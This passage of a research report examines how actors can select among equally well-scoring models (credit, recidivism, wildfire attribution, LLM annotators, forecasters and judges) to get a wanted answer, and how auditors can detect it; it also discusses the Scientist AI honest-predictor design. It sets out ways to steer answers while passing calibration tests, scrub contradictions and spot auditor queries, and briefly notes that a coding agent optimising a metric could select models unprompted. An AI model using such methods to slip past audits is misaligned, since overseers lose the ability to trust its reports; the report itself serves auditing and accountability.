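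People who would never lie may also choose a model for the answer it gives. An analyst who sees four answers before choosing a model can easily find good reasons to prefer the one that gives the expected result, and may believe those reasons. Selection can happen even when no person has a motive, as in Chou and colleagues' example of a coding agent (an AI system that writes and runs programs) with simple instructions to compare models and optimise some metric.

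### The objection that a correct posterior leaves no choice

A Bayesian might say that the whole problem comes from using models that merely score well. Given one prior, one hypothesis class and one dataset, there is one posterior. It gives one probability for each query, so an actor who reports that probability has nothing to select.

Scientist AI, a design for an AI system that answers questions without pursuing goals, depends on this property. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues proposed it in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) because they fear that AI systems with goals of their own will deceive people or escape their control. Its world model generates theories that explain the data, and its inference machine uses those theories to estimate the probability of an answer Y to a question X. Every query has a "unique correct probability" according to the world model, so a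 system trained to the optimum would have no freedom to choose a different answer in order to influence anyone. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues add that in practice training will not reach the optimum, so the outputs will be approximations.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give a formal version. They start from a prior P₀ and a dataset Dₙ. Every entry in the dataset is either an established fact, such as a measurement, or a record that somebody made a claim, so that the system does not mistake common assertions for truths. The target is the posterior

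Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ),

which has a single value for any query to which the prior and data give a non-zero probability. A neural network, the Predictor, learns to approximate it. The training objective is zero when the Predictor matches Pₙ on every query and positive otherwise. The 2026 paper calls such a Predictor honest in the sense that its outputs are "fixed by the prior, model class, and data" and do not depend on how useful their effects would be to anyone. An honest Predictor in this sense can still be wrong.

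To protect this property, Bengio and colleagues forbid any training signal that rewards a Predictor for the consequences of its answers. The ban also covers how developers choose among checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training. They may compare checkpoints by performance on the fixed dataset, but not by the actual, predicted or desired effects of their answers. A separate layer of software, the scaffold, must use explicit, audited criteria to decide which answers to release.

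One of the scaffold's tasks shows that even a unique posterior can leave more than one answer to publish. When a forecast affects what it predicts, as a published price forecast can move the price, several forecasts may each come true if published. The scaffold then has to choose among them, again by audited criteria.

The 2026 paper states a guarantee for a single Predictor and leaves open whether the guarantee extends to several Predictors that interact. The paper explicitly excludes cases where people deploy an honest Predictor in harmful ways, or where somebody engineers the prior or the data so that the correct posterior itself leads to harm.

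The objection therefore holds for an actor who has one prior, one dataset and the exact posterior, but fails if the actor has several versions of any of these. The examples that follow are this report's inferences from the design.

Suppose the exact posterior for a loan applicant is 74%, and two training runs with different random seeds give 72% and 76%. Both are good approximations, but with a cut-off at 75% they lead to opposite decisions. Larger errors can also remain after training. Bengio and colleagues assume that with enough training, the Predictor will be close to the posterior on almost all queries, but accept that it may be overconfident on rare ones. Different Predictors may be overconfident on different queries. More computing power should shrink these differences, but an actor can look for the queries where they remain.

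Even with only one Predictor, an actor may be able to choose between predictions. In the slower of its two modes, the Predictor averages over a small random sample of possible explanations. Unless someone fixes the random seed, two runs on the same query can return different probabilities, and the actor can rerun the query until it returns a convenient one.

The two analysts who had seen four loans in a new town estimated the next applicant's chance of repaying at 67% and 36%. Each had calculated an exact posterior, but from a different prior. An actor who has committed to both priors has two correct answers to choose from. The 2026 paper calls for a broad, neutral prior and suggests one that favours hypotheses with short descriptions. But the length of a description depends on the language it is written in, so more than one prior fits that suggestion. The choice between them matters mainly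 where data are scarce, as they were for the two analysts.

The 2026 paper sets requirements for sorting the data into facts and claims but gives no finished procedure. Two teams could sort the same sources into different datasets, each with its own unique posterior.

Black and colleagues describe the same gap between theory and practice for ordinary models. The Bayes-optimal predictor, which makes the fewest errors that the available information allows, is generally unique. As a model's error approaches that minimum, its predictions must approach the optimal ones, provided that no case is close to a coin toss. But models built in practice are far enough from the optimum that they can still disagree substantially. Fisher and colleagues point out that merging them into one does not necessarily remove the choice, because many different combinations may fit the data well.

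The rules in the 2026 paper would stop some forms of selection. A developer could not choose a checkpoint for its answers to important queries, and a scaffold could not switch between Predictors by a secret criterion. But neither rule covers a person who owns several finished Predictors and decides each time which one to quote. The paper sets this kind of misuse aside, though its definition of honesty still applies to what the person reports. Under that definition, an honest output does not depend on how useful its effects would be. This person picks each answer for its effects, so the system made up of the person and the Predictors is dishonest even if every Predictor in it is honest.

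## Experiments on selecting for a wanted answer

Chou and colleagues tested how many decisions a developer could reverse by choosing among models that score about equally well. They trained thousands of models on the same data, kept those that scored about as well as an honestly chosen reference model, and looked for people for whom at least one of these models gave a different decision from the reference model. The same kind of search can also serve other purposes, such as finding a model whose explanation raises no suspicion.

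### Reversing decisions about individuals

The experiment used four public datasets:

- **HELOC:** about 10,000 applications for a home-equity credit line, with repayment as the outcome.
- **COMPAS:** 5,278 defendants in Broward County, Florida, with rearrest within two years as the outcome.
- **Adult:** 48,842 people from the 1994 US census, with an income above $50,000 as the outcome.
- **German credit:** 1,000 loan applicants at a German bank, classed as good or bad risks.

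For each dataset, the procedure went like this:

1. Split the data into 60% for training, 20% for validation (comparing models) and 20% for testing.
2. Build the reference model as an analyst with no stake in any person would. For each of five model types, including boosted trees and neural networks, try 30 random combinations of data cleaning, settings and seed. Score each with its raw probabilities and with three calibration curves, which gives 600 candidates. Add TabPFN, a pretrained model for tables, in each of its settings. The candidate with the lowest Brier score on the validation data becomes the reference.
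3. Build the actor's pool in the same way but with 450 combinations per type, three seeds for every TabPFN setting and 20 retrainings of each type's best model with new seeds. This took between 2,398 and 2,782 training runs per dataset, before calibration multiplied the number of candidates.
4. Keep every model in the pool whose validation score is within the tolerance.
5. For each person in the test data, check whether any kept model reverses the reference model's decision.

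The "reach" is the share of people for whom some model does so. It is ambiguity measured over the models actually trained. The tolerance is a percentage of the reference model's Brier score, so a tolerance of 1% around a score of 0.170 admits models that score up to 0.1717. The table gives the reach at three tolerances, with the number of models in the Rashomon set in brackets.

| Dataset | People tested | 0.1% tolerance | 1% tolerance | 5% tolerance |
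| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HELOC | 1,899 | 0% (0) | 12.8% (56) | 61.9% (1,972) |
| COMPAS | 563 | 25.4% (30) | 38.4% (275) | 75.8% (1,405) |
| Adult | 9,761 | 1.7% (8) | 4.6% (90) | 18.3% (700) |
| German credit | 200 | 41.5% (12) | 48.5% (26) | 68.5% (294) |

A 1% difference in Brier score is too small for most users to care about, but on German credit it let the actor control almost half of all decisions. The COMPAS figure is close to the 44% that Marx and colleagues found for linear classifiers, although they used a different tolerance and searched the whole model class.

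Most of these pools contain far more models than an actor would likely record in advance, so the figures are upper limits for someone who commits to only some of the models. But even a small pool can reverse many decisions. On German credit, the only 12 models within 0.1% of the reference could together reverse 41.5% of decisions. Those 12 were selected using only validation scores, so a bank could have recorded the same models in advance and used them on later applicants. On Adult, the eight models within the same tolerance could reverse only 1.7%.

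Reach counts reversals in both directions, including those that correct the reference model's mistakes. A lender that only wants to turn a no into a yes could therefore use just some of them.

Chou and colleagues then made it harder for a model to qualify. Besides the Brier score, it had to pass four checks:

- It had to rank people by risk nearly as well as the best model. The measure was the AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random positive case than to a random negative one.
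- Its average prediction had to be close to the actual frequency of the outcome.
- Its probabilities could not be much too extreme or much too timid.
- The gap in favourable decisions between demographic groups could not be significantly worse than the reference model's. HELOC has no such groups, so this check did not apply there.

At a tolerance of 1%, reach fell to 9.3% on HELOC, 22.9% on COMPAS, 3.4% on Adult and 35.0% on German credit. The extra checks removed between a quarter and two fifths of the actor's options. On HELOC and Adult, the ranking check caused almost all of the reduction, because dropping it brought reach back to about its earlier level. On German credit, the calibration checks mattered more, and reach would have been 9.5 percentage points higher without them.

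Someone who is still free to edit a trained model's parameters can go further and reverse almost any single decision.

### Why the datasets differ

The number of available models does not explain the differences in reach. At 1%, German credit had 26 models and a reach of 48.5%, while Adult had 90 models and a reach of 4.6%.

One likely cause is the share of people near the cut-off. On the nine credit datasets that Cavus studied, good models almost never disagreed with the best one about people for whom their average confidence was above 90%. Near the 50% cut-off, between 50% and 80% of the good models disagreed with it. Rearrest is hard to predict from the few facts in the COMPAS data, so models give many defendants a probability close to 50%, and a small change in the model is enough to move them across the cut-off. Age, education and occupation predict income better, so models can probably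 give a larger share of the people in Adult a probability far from 50%.

Another cause is the amount of data. The German models learned from only 600 applicants, so quite different patterns could fit the data. The validation set had only 200, so a single person could decide whether a model qualified. Suppose the reference model scores 0.170, which makes the 1% tolerance 0.0017. If another model gives one applicant who repaid a 20% chance instead of 80%, that applicant's squared error rises from 0.04 to 0.64 and the average over 200 people rises by 0.003. This exceeds the tolerance, so a model that differs from the reference on many applicants can qualify only if its gains and losses happen to cancel. With 200 people, this can happen by luck. Adult's validation set had more than 9,700 people, so the same change for one person moves the average by about 0.00006 and luck plays a much smaller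 part. The small German test set also makes the reach uncertain by about seven percentage points either way.

HELOC needs a different explanation, because repayment is not easy to predict either. The reference model was hard to match on this dataset. No model in the pool came within 0.1% of it and only 56 came within 1%, but 1,972 came within 5%, and reach rose from 12.8% to 61.9%. On data like these, whoever sets the tolerance largely decides how much choice the actor has.

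### When calibration adds disagreement

Each trained model except TabPFN entered the pool four times, because the developer could leave its scores raw or adjust them with one of three curves: Platt scaling, isotonic regression or a spline. The choice of curve looks like a technical detail, so a developer could easily use it to hide a preference.

Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve that keeps applicants in the same order, so it changes decisions only by moving the effective cut-off. If the cut-off is 50% and the curve maps a raw score of 46% to 50%, everyone with a raw score between 46% and 50% goes from a no to a yes. Isotonic regression fits a curve made of flat steps, so it can raise or lower the scores of a small group of applicants together. A spline is a smooth curve made of several joined pieces.

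Cavus tested Platt scaling, isotonic regression and beta calibration, which preserves the order of predictions as Platt scaling does but can fit more curve shapes. Automated software trained up to 20 models per dataset, including boosted trees, random forests, neural networks and logistic regressions. The Rashomon set contained every model whose AUC was within 5% of the best one. Cavus fitted calibration curves for each model on a separate 20% of the data and measured disagreement on a final 20%. Disagreement was the share of the other models in the set whose prediction for a person differed from the best model's, averaged over people. If only one model in 20 gives a person a different prediction, this average barely changes, whereas reach counts that person in full.

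Calibration usually reduced disagreement. Among people with the more common outcome, the average share of contradicting models fell from 6.2% to about 2%. But disagreement grew on the German credit dataset and on a dataset of 1,319 credit-card applications.

An invented example shows how fitting a curve on too few cases could have this effect. Suppose ten of the 200 German applicants used to fit the curve have raw scores between 45% and 50%, and that the long-run repayment rate for such people is 47%. There is a 31% chance that six or more of the ten repaid. If so, a step fitted to them alone would raise the whole group's scores to 60% or more, and everyone in it would get a yes. Another model puts a slightly different ten people in that range and may lower their scores instead.

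Two datasets are weak support for a general rule. A third, with 1,225 people, is just as small, and Cavus lists it neither among the clear improvements nor among the exceptions. The paper also cites the German result of Chou and colleagues as independent confirmation, but it wrongly says that adding calibration checks raised reach by 9.5 points, when dropping them did. The checks also differ from the curves in that they exclude badly calibrated models rather than alter a model's scores.

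The most useful number for someone selecting answers would be how many decisions change when the same model is used with a different curve. Cavus's experiment didn't measure this because all the models compared used the same kind of curve. The reach figures include switches between curves but don't separate them from the other choices.

### Moving an estimate about climate change

Selection can also change an estimate that averages over many cases. Chou and colleagues used records of 17,910 fire days in California between 2003 and 2020. On 380 of them, a fire grew by more than 10,000 acres in a single day. A model learns from these records how weather, terrain and vegetation affect the probability of such extreme growth. The analyst then feeds it the same days again with the temperature and dryness of a pre-industrial climate, and compares:

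share of risk due to climate change = 1 − (average probability in the pre-industrial climate ÷ observed frequency).

The observed frequency of extreme days is 380 in 17,910, or 2.1%. The reference model attributed a share of 0.32 to climate change, which means there would have been about 258 extreme days without it. Among the candidates in the actor's pool of 3,200 that came within 1% of the reference model's Brier score, the share ranged from −0.11 to 0.48. A share of −0.11 means the pre-industrial climate would have produced 422 extreme days, so climate change reduced the risk, while a share of 0.48 means that climate would have produced 198.

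The range is wide because the score tests the models only on recorded days. Nobody has observed a California fire in a pre-industrial climate with today's vegetation, so models that agree on the recorded days can diverge when an analyst lowers the temperature, and there is no observed outcome to show which is right.

A negative share is physically implausible, and a court would probably question it. A defendant would do better to pick a model that gives 0.05, which looks cautious and would still cut the estimated damages. The extra performance checks don't prevent this, because they narrowed the range to between 0.01 and 0.32, which removed the models above the reference but left nearly everything below it. The checks also involved discretion, since the original ranking check excluded every wildfire model, including the reference, and the researchers loosened it for these data.

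The overall estimate involves one-off selection, since a single model supplies the predictions for all days. But lawsuits usually concern one event, which lets a party choose a model for the day in dispute. On 89% of the 380 extreme days, some model within the tolerance reversed the sign of that day's share. On 69%, some model gave a share above 0.5, the usual legal threshold for finding climate change more likely than not responsible. With the extra checks, these figures fell to 72% and 36%.

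The two sides of a lawsuit could therefore draw on the same set of models. Since the two groups of days make up 89% and 69% of all extreme days, they must overlap on at least 58% of them. On each of those days, one acceptable model implies that climate change made the fire's growth less likely, and another implies that it was probably to blame.

These experiments show that someone could select a model for the answer it gives. How often anyone does this is unknown, and Chou and colleagues accept that it may be impossible to find out. They argue that it is still a concern because some people have an incentive to do it. Litigants gain from a favourable model, and a bank may prefer a risk model that assigns its loans a lower risk of default.

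### Language models that label texts

Social scientists increasingly use language models to label texts, for example by marking each sentence of a party manifesto as economically left-wing or right-wing. They then use the labels to test a hypothesis, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing sentences than Labour ones. The choice of model and the wording of the instructions can change the labels and therefore the conclusion.

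In *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), Baumann, Röttger and colleagues repeated 37 labelling tasks from published studies with 18 language models and between five and seven versions of the instructions, giving at least 90 combinations of model and instructions per task. They used the labels from each combination to test 2,361 hypotheses about whether a label was more common in one group of texts than in another. They then compared the results with those of the same tests on human labels. They counted a difference as real if it was statistically significant in the human labels, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large less than 5% of the time.

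An actor free to pick any combination could get a wrong result almost whenever they wanted:

| Wanted result | Hypotheses for which some combination gives it |
| --- | --- |
| A significant difference where the human labels show none | 94.4% |
| No significant difference where the human labels show one | 98.1% |
| A significant difference in the opposite direction | 68.3% |

The correct result was also available in more than 96% of cases, so the combinations do not all err together.

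These 18 models differ widely in accuracy. The smallest have about a billion parameters and make many more labelling errors than the largest, so an attentive reviewer could object to some of the choices. When Baumann and colleagues allowed only the seven best models, choosing among them could still produce false differences for 69.7% of the hypotheses without a real one, and hide real differences in 68.1% of cases. These figures are a better guide to selection among credible models, though the seven were not matched in accuracy within a strict tolerance.

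Deliberate search has to be kept apart from honest error. A researcher who picks one reasonable combination, with no wish for any result, will also sometimes be wrong. For GPT-4o, the most reliable of the 18, labels produced a false difference in 26.3% of cases where none existed. Where a difference did exist, they missed it in 31.7% of cases and reversed it in 4.3%. Baumann and colleagues average the error rates for the two kinds of hypothesis:

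(26.3% + 31.7% + 4.3%) ÷ 2 ≈ 31%.

This 31% is an average over combinations, while for the 94.4%, one combination that gives the wanted result is enough. The 31% relates to the 94.4% much as the average disagreement between models relates to ambiguity.

For the seven best models, a combination drawn at random produces a false difference about 27% of the time, and choosing freely among all their combinations raises this to 69.7%. The rate for a researcher who had committed in advance to a handful of these combinations would typically fall somewhere in between.

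Even 69.7% is much lower than independent errors would produce. Seven models with five sets of instructions make 35 combinations, and if each had an independent 27% chance of a false difference, at least one would almost always produce one. The errors must therefore cluster on the same hypotheses. They are most common where the human result is close to the threshold of significance. There, the rate of false differences approaches 70%, so an actor would need to try very few combinations to find one.

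Unclear texts give the actor more answers to choose from. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 13 language models labelled texts that several people had also labelled. When two people agreed on a text, the models' average agreement with a third person was about 0.89. When the two disagreed, it fell to 0.66, and the models also contradicted each other much more. Baumann and colleagues had removed texts on which human labellers disagreed, so their high figures don't depend on the most debatable texts. A study that kept such texts might offer the actor still more choice.

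All 18 models date from 2025 or earlier. Larger models made fewer errors, but the gains were shrinking. Going from 8 to 70 billion parameters lowered the Llama models' overall error rate only from 36.6% to 31.6%.

### Forecasters with similar scores

A forecaster built on a language model is closer to the predictors in a committed set, because it returns a probability for any question. Tao, Li and Fan (2026) compared several such forecasters in *ForecastGym*. They recorded what commercial search services returned for 150 prediction-market questions while the questions were still open. Once the outcomes were known, they had every model forecast from the same recorded pages. On the 144 settled questions, GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had Brier scores of 0.217, 0.218 and 0.220. The order changed when they were ranked by accuracy, with DeepSeek first. Because the differences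 in Brier score were not statistically significant, an actor could honestly call the three equally good.

The models tested disagreed more when the event was at least a week away than in the final days before it, although their scores were about the same throughout. An actor who answers questions early therefore has a wider range of predictions to choose from.

A single model can also supply several predictors. Tao and colleagues gave Gemini the results of different search services, which returned largely different pages for the same question. With three of the four services, Gemini's scores were between 0.212 and 0.218. In another comparison, Gemini either kept short notes as new evidence came in or reread all the evidence each time. The two versions did not differ significantly in score. Their forecasts were only about three percentage points apart on average, but were more than five points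 apart 15% of the time. Differences of more than five points matter mostly near a cut-off.

Other studies suggest that language models make very similar forecasts, which would leave an actor little to select from. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 resolved questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro concludes that the three models work like a single oracle with some noise added.

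For selection, though, the noise is the part that counts, and it is larger than the correlation suggests. An error is the forecast minus the outcome. Both models face the same outcome, so it cancels when one error is subtracted from the other, and what remains is the difference between the forecasts. GPT-4o and Gemini had almost identical Brier scores, 0.183 and 0.182. Their error correlation of 0.75, together with each model's average error, implies that the product of their errors averaged about 0.1405. The mean squared difference between their forecasts was therefore

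0.183 + 0.182 − 2 × 0.1405 = 0.084.

The square root is 0.29, so the two forecasts typically differed by about 29 percentage points. Squaring gives extra weight to the largest gaps, and these models are several generations old. Still, forecasters with highly correlated errors can evidently differ enough to leave plenty of choice between their forecasts. The errors correlate partly because a surprising outcome makes every forecaster look wrong at once.

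Correlation between the forecasts themselves is better evidence of agreement. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), seven language models predicted the probabilities of a home win, a draw and an away win in soccer matches. Their Brier scores were close, and their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.943. An actor who had committed to all seven could have changed very little by choosing among them, except where a decision depended on a difference of a few percentage points.

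An actor who wants to call several forecasters equally good also has some freedom to choose the test. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, ranked 15 language models on 208 prediction-market questions, then on 94 questions that had resolved after all the models' training data ended. Some models could have seen the outcomes of the first set during training. The two rankings correlated at only 0.53, and Claude Opus 4.6 fell from second place to ninth. Two forecasters can therefore look equally credible on one set of questions but not on the other.

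### Judges with similar scores

Developers also use language models to judge which of two answers is better, and it is easy to find single cases where these judges disagree. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), 19 judges split 8 to 11 over which of two replies about home workouts was better. Judges that picked different winners still averaged 86% agreement on the replies' individual qualities. This suggests that they weighed the same qualities differently, and a test score can't show which weighting is right.

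*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that different judges gave the same verdict on 76% of items. A single judge, asked again with a setting that allows random variation, gave the same verdict only 86% of the time. An actor who can rerun one judge without a fixed random seed therefore has some of the choice of verdicts that several judges would provide.

When verdicts are added up into a ranking, some of this disagreement averages out. In *Magis-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of tasks for court judges, four language models ranked the competing systems almost identically. Rankings depended more on the judge in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026), which used five judges and 4,000 pairs of chatbot answers on which users had voted. The match between each judge's ranking of nine chatbots and the users' ranking ranged from 0.17 to 0.89, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no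 relation. Users ranked Claude Opus 4 seventh, while two newer Claude models, acting as judges, ranked it fourth. A company could therefore report a better rank for that chatbot by choosing one of those two judges.

But those judges did not all match the users equally well. The two that matched best, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, both scored 0.89. The users had a clear favourite in 23 pairs of chatbots, and both judges picked it in 22. They were wrong about the same pair, so choosing between them could not have changed any of the 23 conclusions. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a similar tendency on a larger scale. The errors of ten judges had an average correlation of 0.21, and the correlation was stronger among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies. If that holds generally, an actor limited to the best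 judges will find fewer cases where they differ.

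## What evidence selection leaves

An auditor who sees only the reported answers can compare them with the outcomes or with each other. Answers that an actor picked for being high will be too high on average, and answers to related questions may contradict each other. How easily the auditor can detect either problem depends mostly on how often the actor selects.

### A steered forecast with an unchanged score

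Someone flips two fair coins, A and B. An event has a 10% chance of happening if neither coin shows heads, 50% if one does and 90% if both do. Model A receives only the result of coin A, and model B only the result of coin B. Each model gives the event a 70% chance if its coin shows heads and 30% if it shows tails.

| Coins | True probability | Model A | Model B | Higher answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
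| Both heads | 90% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| A heads, B tails | 50% | 70% | 30% | 70% |
| A tails, B heads | 50% | 30% | 70% | 70% |
| Both tails | 10% | 30% | 30% | 30% |

Both models are calibrated. When coin A shows heads, for example, the true probability is equally likely to be 90% or 50%, so the event happens 70% of the time. Each model has a Brier score of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21.

Suppose an actor who wants the event to look likely always reports the higher answer. The choice matters only when the coins differ. The true probability is then 50%, and the two answers, 70% and 30%, are equally far from it. Reporting the higher one therefore leaves the Brier score at 0.21, and an auditor who checks only that score won't detect the selection.

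The steering does show in the averages. The mean forecast is 60% (three quarters of the forecasts are 70% and one quarter are 30%), but the events happen only 50% of the time. Events forecast at 70% happen 63% of the time, and events forecast at 30% happen 10% of the time.

### How many outcomes an auditor needs

The auditor can subtract each outcome (1 or 0) from its forecast and average the differences. Without steering, the average should be close to zero. If the actor steers every query, it should be close to 0.1. The differences have a variance of about 0.20, so the average reaches two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out chance, after

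4 × 0.20 ÷ 0.1² = 80 outcomes.

If the actor steers only some queries, at random, and the auditor doesn't know which, the number rises steeply:

| Share of queries steered | Average excess | Outcomes needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 10 points | 80 |
| 50% | 5 points | about 330 |
| 20% | 2 points | about 2,100 |
| 5% | 0.5 points | about 33,600 |

Even with these numbers, the auditor would cross the threshold only about half the time. An 80% chance of detection would require roughly twice as many outcomes. Knowing which 5% of queries the actor had steered would help far more than collecting more outcomes, since the auditor would then need only 1,600 queries to get the 80 steered ones required.

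Looser checks miss a lot of steering. In one of their extra checks on models, Chou and colleagues divided the average prediction by the observed frequency and required the result to be within 0.1 of the best model's. If an auditor applied the same check to the reported answers, with 1 as the best value, full steering would fail with a ratio of 1.2, but an actor who steered just under half of the queries would pass.

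General calibration tests need even more data than the auditor above, who already knows which direction to suspect, because they cover errors of any shape. In a simulation in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020), detecting a calibration error of 2% took more than 10,000 samples, and with fewer than 500 samples, only errors above 10% were reliably detectable. *Universal Inference for Testing Calibration and Specification of Mean Estimates* (2025) reports that a standard test detected a small miscalibration only about 60% of the time, even with 50,000 observations.

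### Steering in both directions

An actor who sometimes wants a high answer and sometimes a low one can pass a calibration test with any number of outcomes. Suppose half the queries concern the actor's friends, who get the higher answer, and half concern strangers, who get the lower one. With 400 queries, spread evenly over the four rows of the table, the results are:

| Reported answer | Friends | Strangers | Total |
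| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 95 events in 150 | 45 events in 50 | 140 in 200 (70%) |
| 30% | 5 events in 50 | 55 events in 150 | 60 in 200 (30%) |

Over all queries, the forecasts are perfectly calibrated and the Brier score is 0.21. The pooled record of answers and outcomes looks exactly like that of one honest model, so no test of that record can detect the selection. The auditor has to split the record by who benefits, which shows that the friends' forecasts are 10 points too high on average and the strangers' 10 points too low. A sample of 80 friends is again enough to put their average error two standard errors from zero.

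In *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion*, Jain and Perchet (2024) work out how much a forecaster with a stake in the audience's decisions can manipulate its forecasts and still pass a calibration test. The forecaster knows the true probabilities and loses the audience's trust if it fails the test. In the long run, it can pass while giving the same forecast to cases with different probabilities, which hides the differences between them, as long as that forecast matches their average.

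In one of their examples, each day's weather has an 80% chance of matching the previous day's. A truthful forecaster announces an 80% chance of rain on half the days and 20% on the other half. Suppose the forecaster sells umbrellas, and customers buy one whenever the forecast is at least 60%. The seller can announce 60% on all the 80% days and on half the 20% days. It will rain on 60% of the days with that forecast, so the seller passes the test and sells umbrellas on three quarters of the days instead of half.

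*A nonmanipulable test* (2009) describes earlier results in which a forecaster who knows nothing about the process generating the outcomes can pass the calibration test whatever happens. An actor with a committed set has less freedom than such a forecaster, because every answer it reports has to come from one of the recorded models.

### Answers that contradict each other

Coherence tests check whether answers to related questions fit together, without using outcomes. Suppose coin A shows heads and coin B shows tails. Model A gives a 70% chance that the event will happen and a 30% chance that it won't, while model B gives 30% and 70%. An actor who always reports the higher answer gives 70% to both questions, for a total of 140%. Each model's own answers add up to 100%, so one such pair shows that neither model gave both answers.

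Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) built an automated test of this kind in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. They collected questions from prediction markets and generated others from news articles. A language model then turned these into sets of related questions, such as a question and its negation, or two questions along with "Will both happen?" and "Will at least one happen?" Each forecaster answered every question separately, and ten rules specified how the answers should fit together.

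The size of a violation is the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the answers. For a question with answer p and its negation with answer q, it is

−2 ln( √(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q) ).

This is zero when p and q add up to 100%. Answers of 50% and 60% give about 0.01, which Paleka and colleagues used as the threshold for failing. The steered answers of 70% and 70% give 0.17.

Forecasters that were more consistent overall also tended to have better Brier scores. But even o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, failed the negation check on 58% of pairs from prediction markets and 52% from news articles, with average violations of 0.07 and 0.08. The steered coin forecaster would fail on the 50% of pairs where the coins differ, with an average violation of 0.09. Based on these figures, an auditor could hardly tell steering from the ordinary incoherence of a single model.

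Newer models contradict themselves less when given all the evidence. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, gave seven recent models short sets of records and asked related questions about each set in separate conversations. The models almost always passed simple checks, such as whether the probabilities they gave for an event and its negation add up to 100%. A clear failure from one of these models would therefore be more suspicious than one from o1-mini.

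Forecasters that search the web are less consistent. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.1 with a search tool and found a mean squared negation error of 0.047, which means that the probabilities it gave a question and its negation typically added up to about 22 percentage points more or less than 100%. The steered coin forecaster would have an error of 0.08. The searches probably explain part of the difference from Potash's results, because they can return different evidence for a question and its negation.

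The ordinary level of incoherence can also differ widely between models with similar accuracy. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models 14 related questions about a stock's next-day return and measured the profit per dollar staked that someone betting against the answers could guarantee. It ranged from 0.002 for the most coherent model to 0.199 for the least, although Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. The steered pair of 70% and 70% would give 0.20, which would stand out against the most coherent model but not against the least coherent. An auditor who can query the recorded models should therefore first measure each one's ordinary incoherence.

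How the auditor asks the questions also affects coherence. In experiments with GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent of the 15, irrelevant remarks in the prompt could raise incoherence tenfold. A user's comment that their gut feeling was about 70% had one of the largest effects. Putting all 14 questions in one prompt removed nearly all incoherence. For an audit, it is better to send related questions separately, because an actor who sees them together can answer them all with the same model.

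Potash's method is a way to separate steering from noise. It used three wordings of some questions to check whether a contradiction persisted or was only random variation, and whether the persistent contradictions leaned in one direction. The models' leans were small and not all in the same direction. An auditor could look for contradictions that persist and lean towards what the actor wants, which is more informative than counting them all.

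### Where these tests fail

A coherence test catches the coin actor only because the actor wants a high answer to both questions. Someone who wants the event to look likely would report 70% for the event and 30% for its negation, both from the same model, and would pass. The test works best on an actor who tells different audiences what each wants to hear, such as an adviser who tells a buyer that a price will probably rise and a seller that it probably won't.

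Many queries have no logical connection to each other. Whether one loan applicant repays doesn't settle whether another will, so no combination of yes/no answers about different applicants is contradictory. An auditor can sometimes create related queries, for example by asking about the same applicant in two ways, but a cautious actor may recognise them and answer honestly.

Rare selection is also hard to detect here, though easier than in the outcomes. Suppose the coin actor normally reports model A but switches to the higher answer on a random 5% of queries. Only 2.5% of pairs would be contradictory. If the models were perfectly coherent, the auditor would need about 120 pairs for a 95% chance of finding at least one contradictory pair. With models like o1-mini, the extra 2.5% would be hard to distinguish from the contradictions that occur anyway.

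An actor can also remove contradictions before anyone sees them. Yuan and colleagues trained a small language model to read a forecaster's answers and reasoning on a group of related questions and revise the answers together. This reduced consistency errors by 82–90%, depending on the type of contradiction, and improved the Brier score by 9%. In a committed set, the revised answers would no longer match any recorded model unless the actor had also recorded the revising model.

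Some outcomes never become known. A bank that refuses a loan doesn't find out whether the applicant would have repaid it, so an actor who steers the predicted chances of repayment down also removes the evidence that they were too low. No one can check the wildfire estimates for a pre-industrial climate either. Calibration tests are useless in such cases, but coherence tests still work. Andrews and Sarkar applied their coherence tests to predictions of a stock's return on a day ten years ahead.

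### What further access reveals

Auditors often get more than the reported answers. Chou and colleagues compare four levels of access for edited models and for models selected from many properly trained ones. Each level includes everything in the rows above it.

| The auditor receives | Edited model | Selected model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Documentation and outputs | Passes | Passes |
| Ability to query the model | Passes | Passes |
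| Training data and code | Identified | Passes |
| Search plan registered in advance | Identified | Identified |

Documentation can be too vague to reveal that a model was edited or selected, and queries don't help, because edited and selected models both answer consistently. With the data and code, the auditor can retrain the model and discover an edit. But retraining a selected model reproduces the model the actor reported, because nothing was wrong with its training. The auditor can check whether the search should have led to that model only if the actor registered a plan in advance.

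This comparison assumes that the actor presents one model. If the actor chooses a model for each query, sending queries is more useful, provided that the actor can't recognise the auditor. The auditor can submit the same application twice, once in the name of the actor's friend and once in a stranger's, and see whether the answers differ. If the models ignore names and are deterministic, different answers mean that a single model didn't decide both applications.

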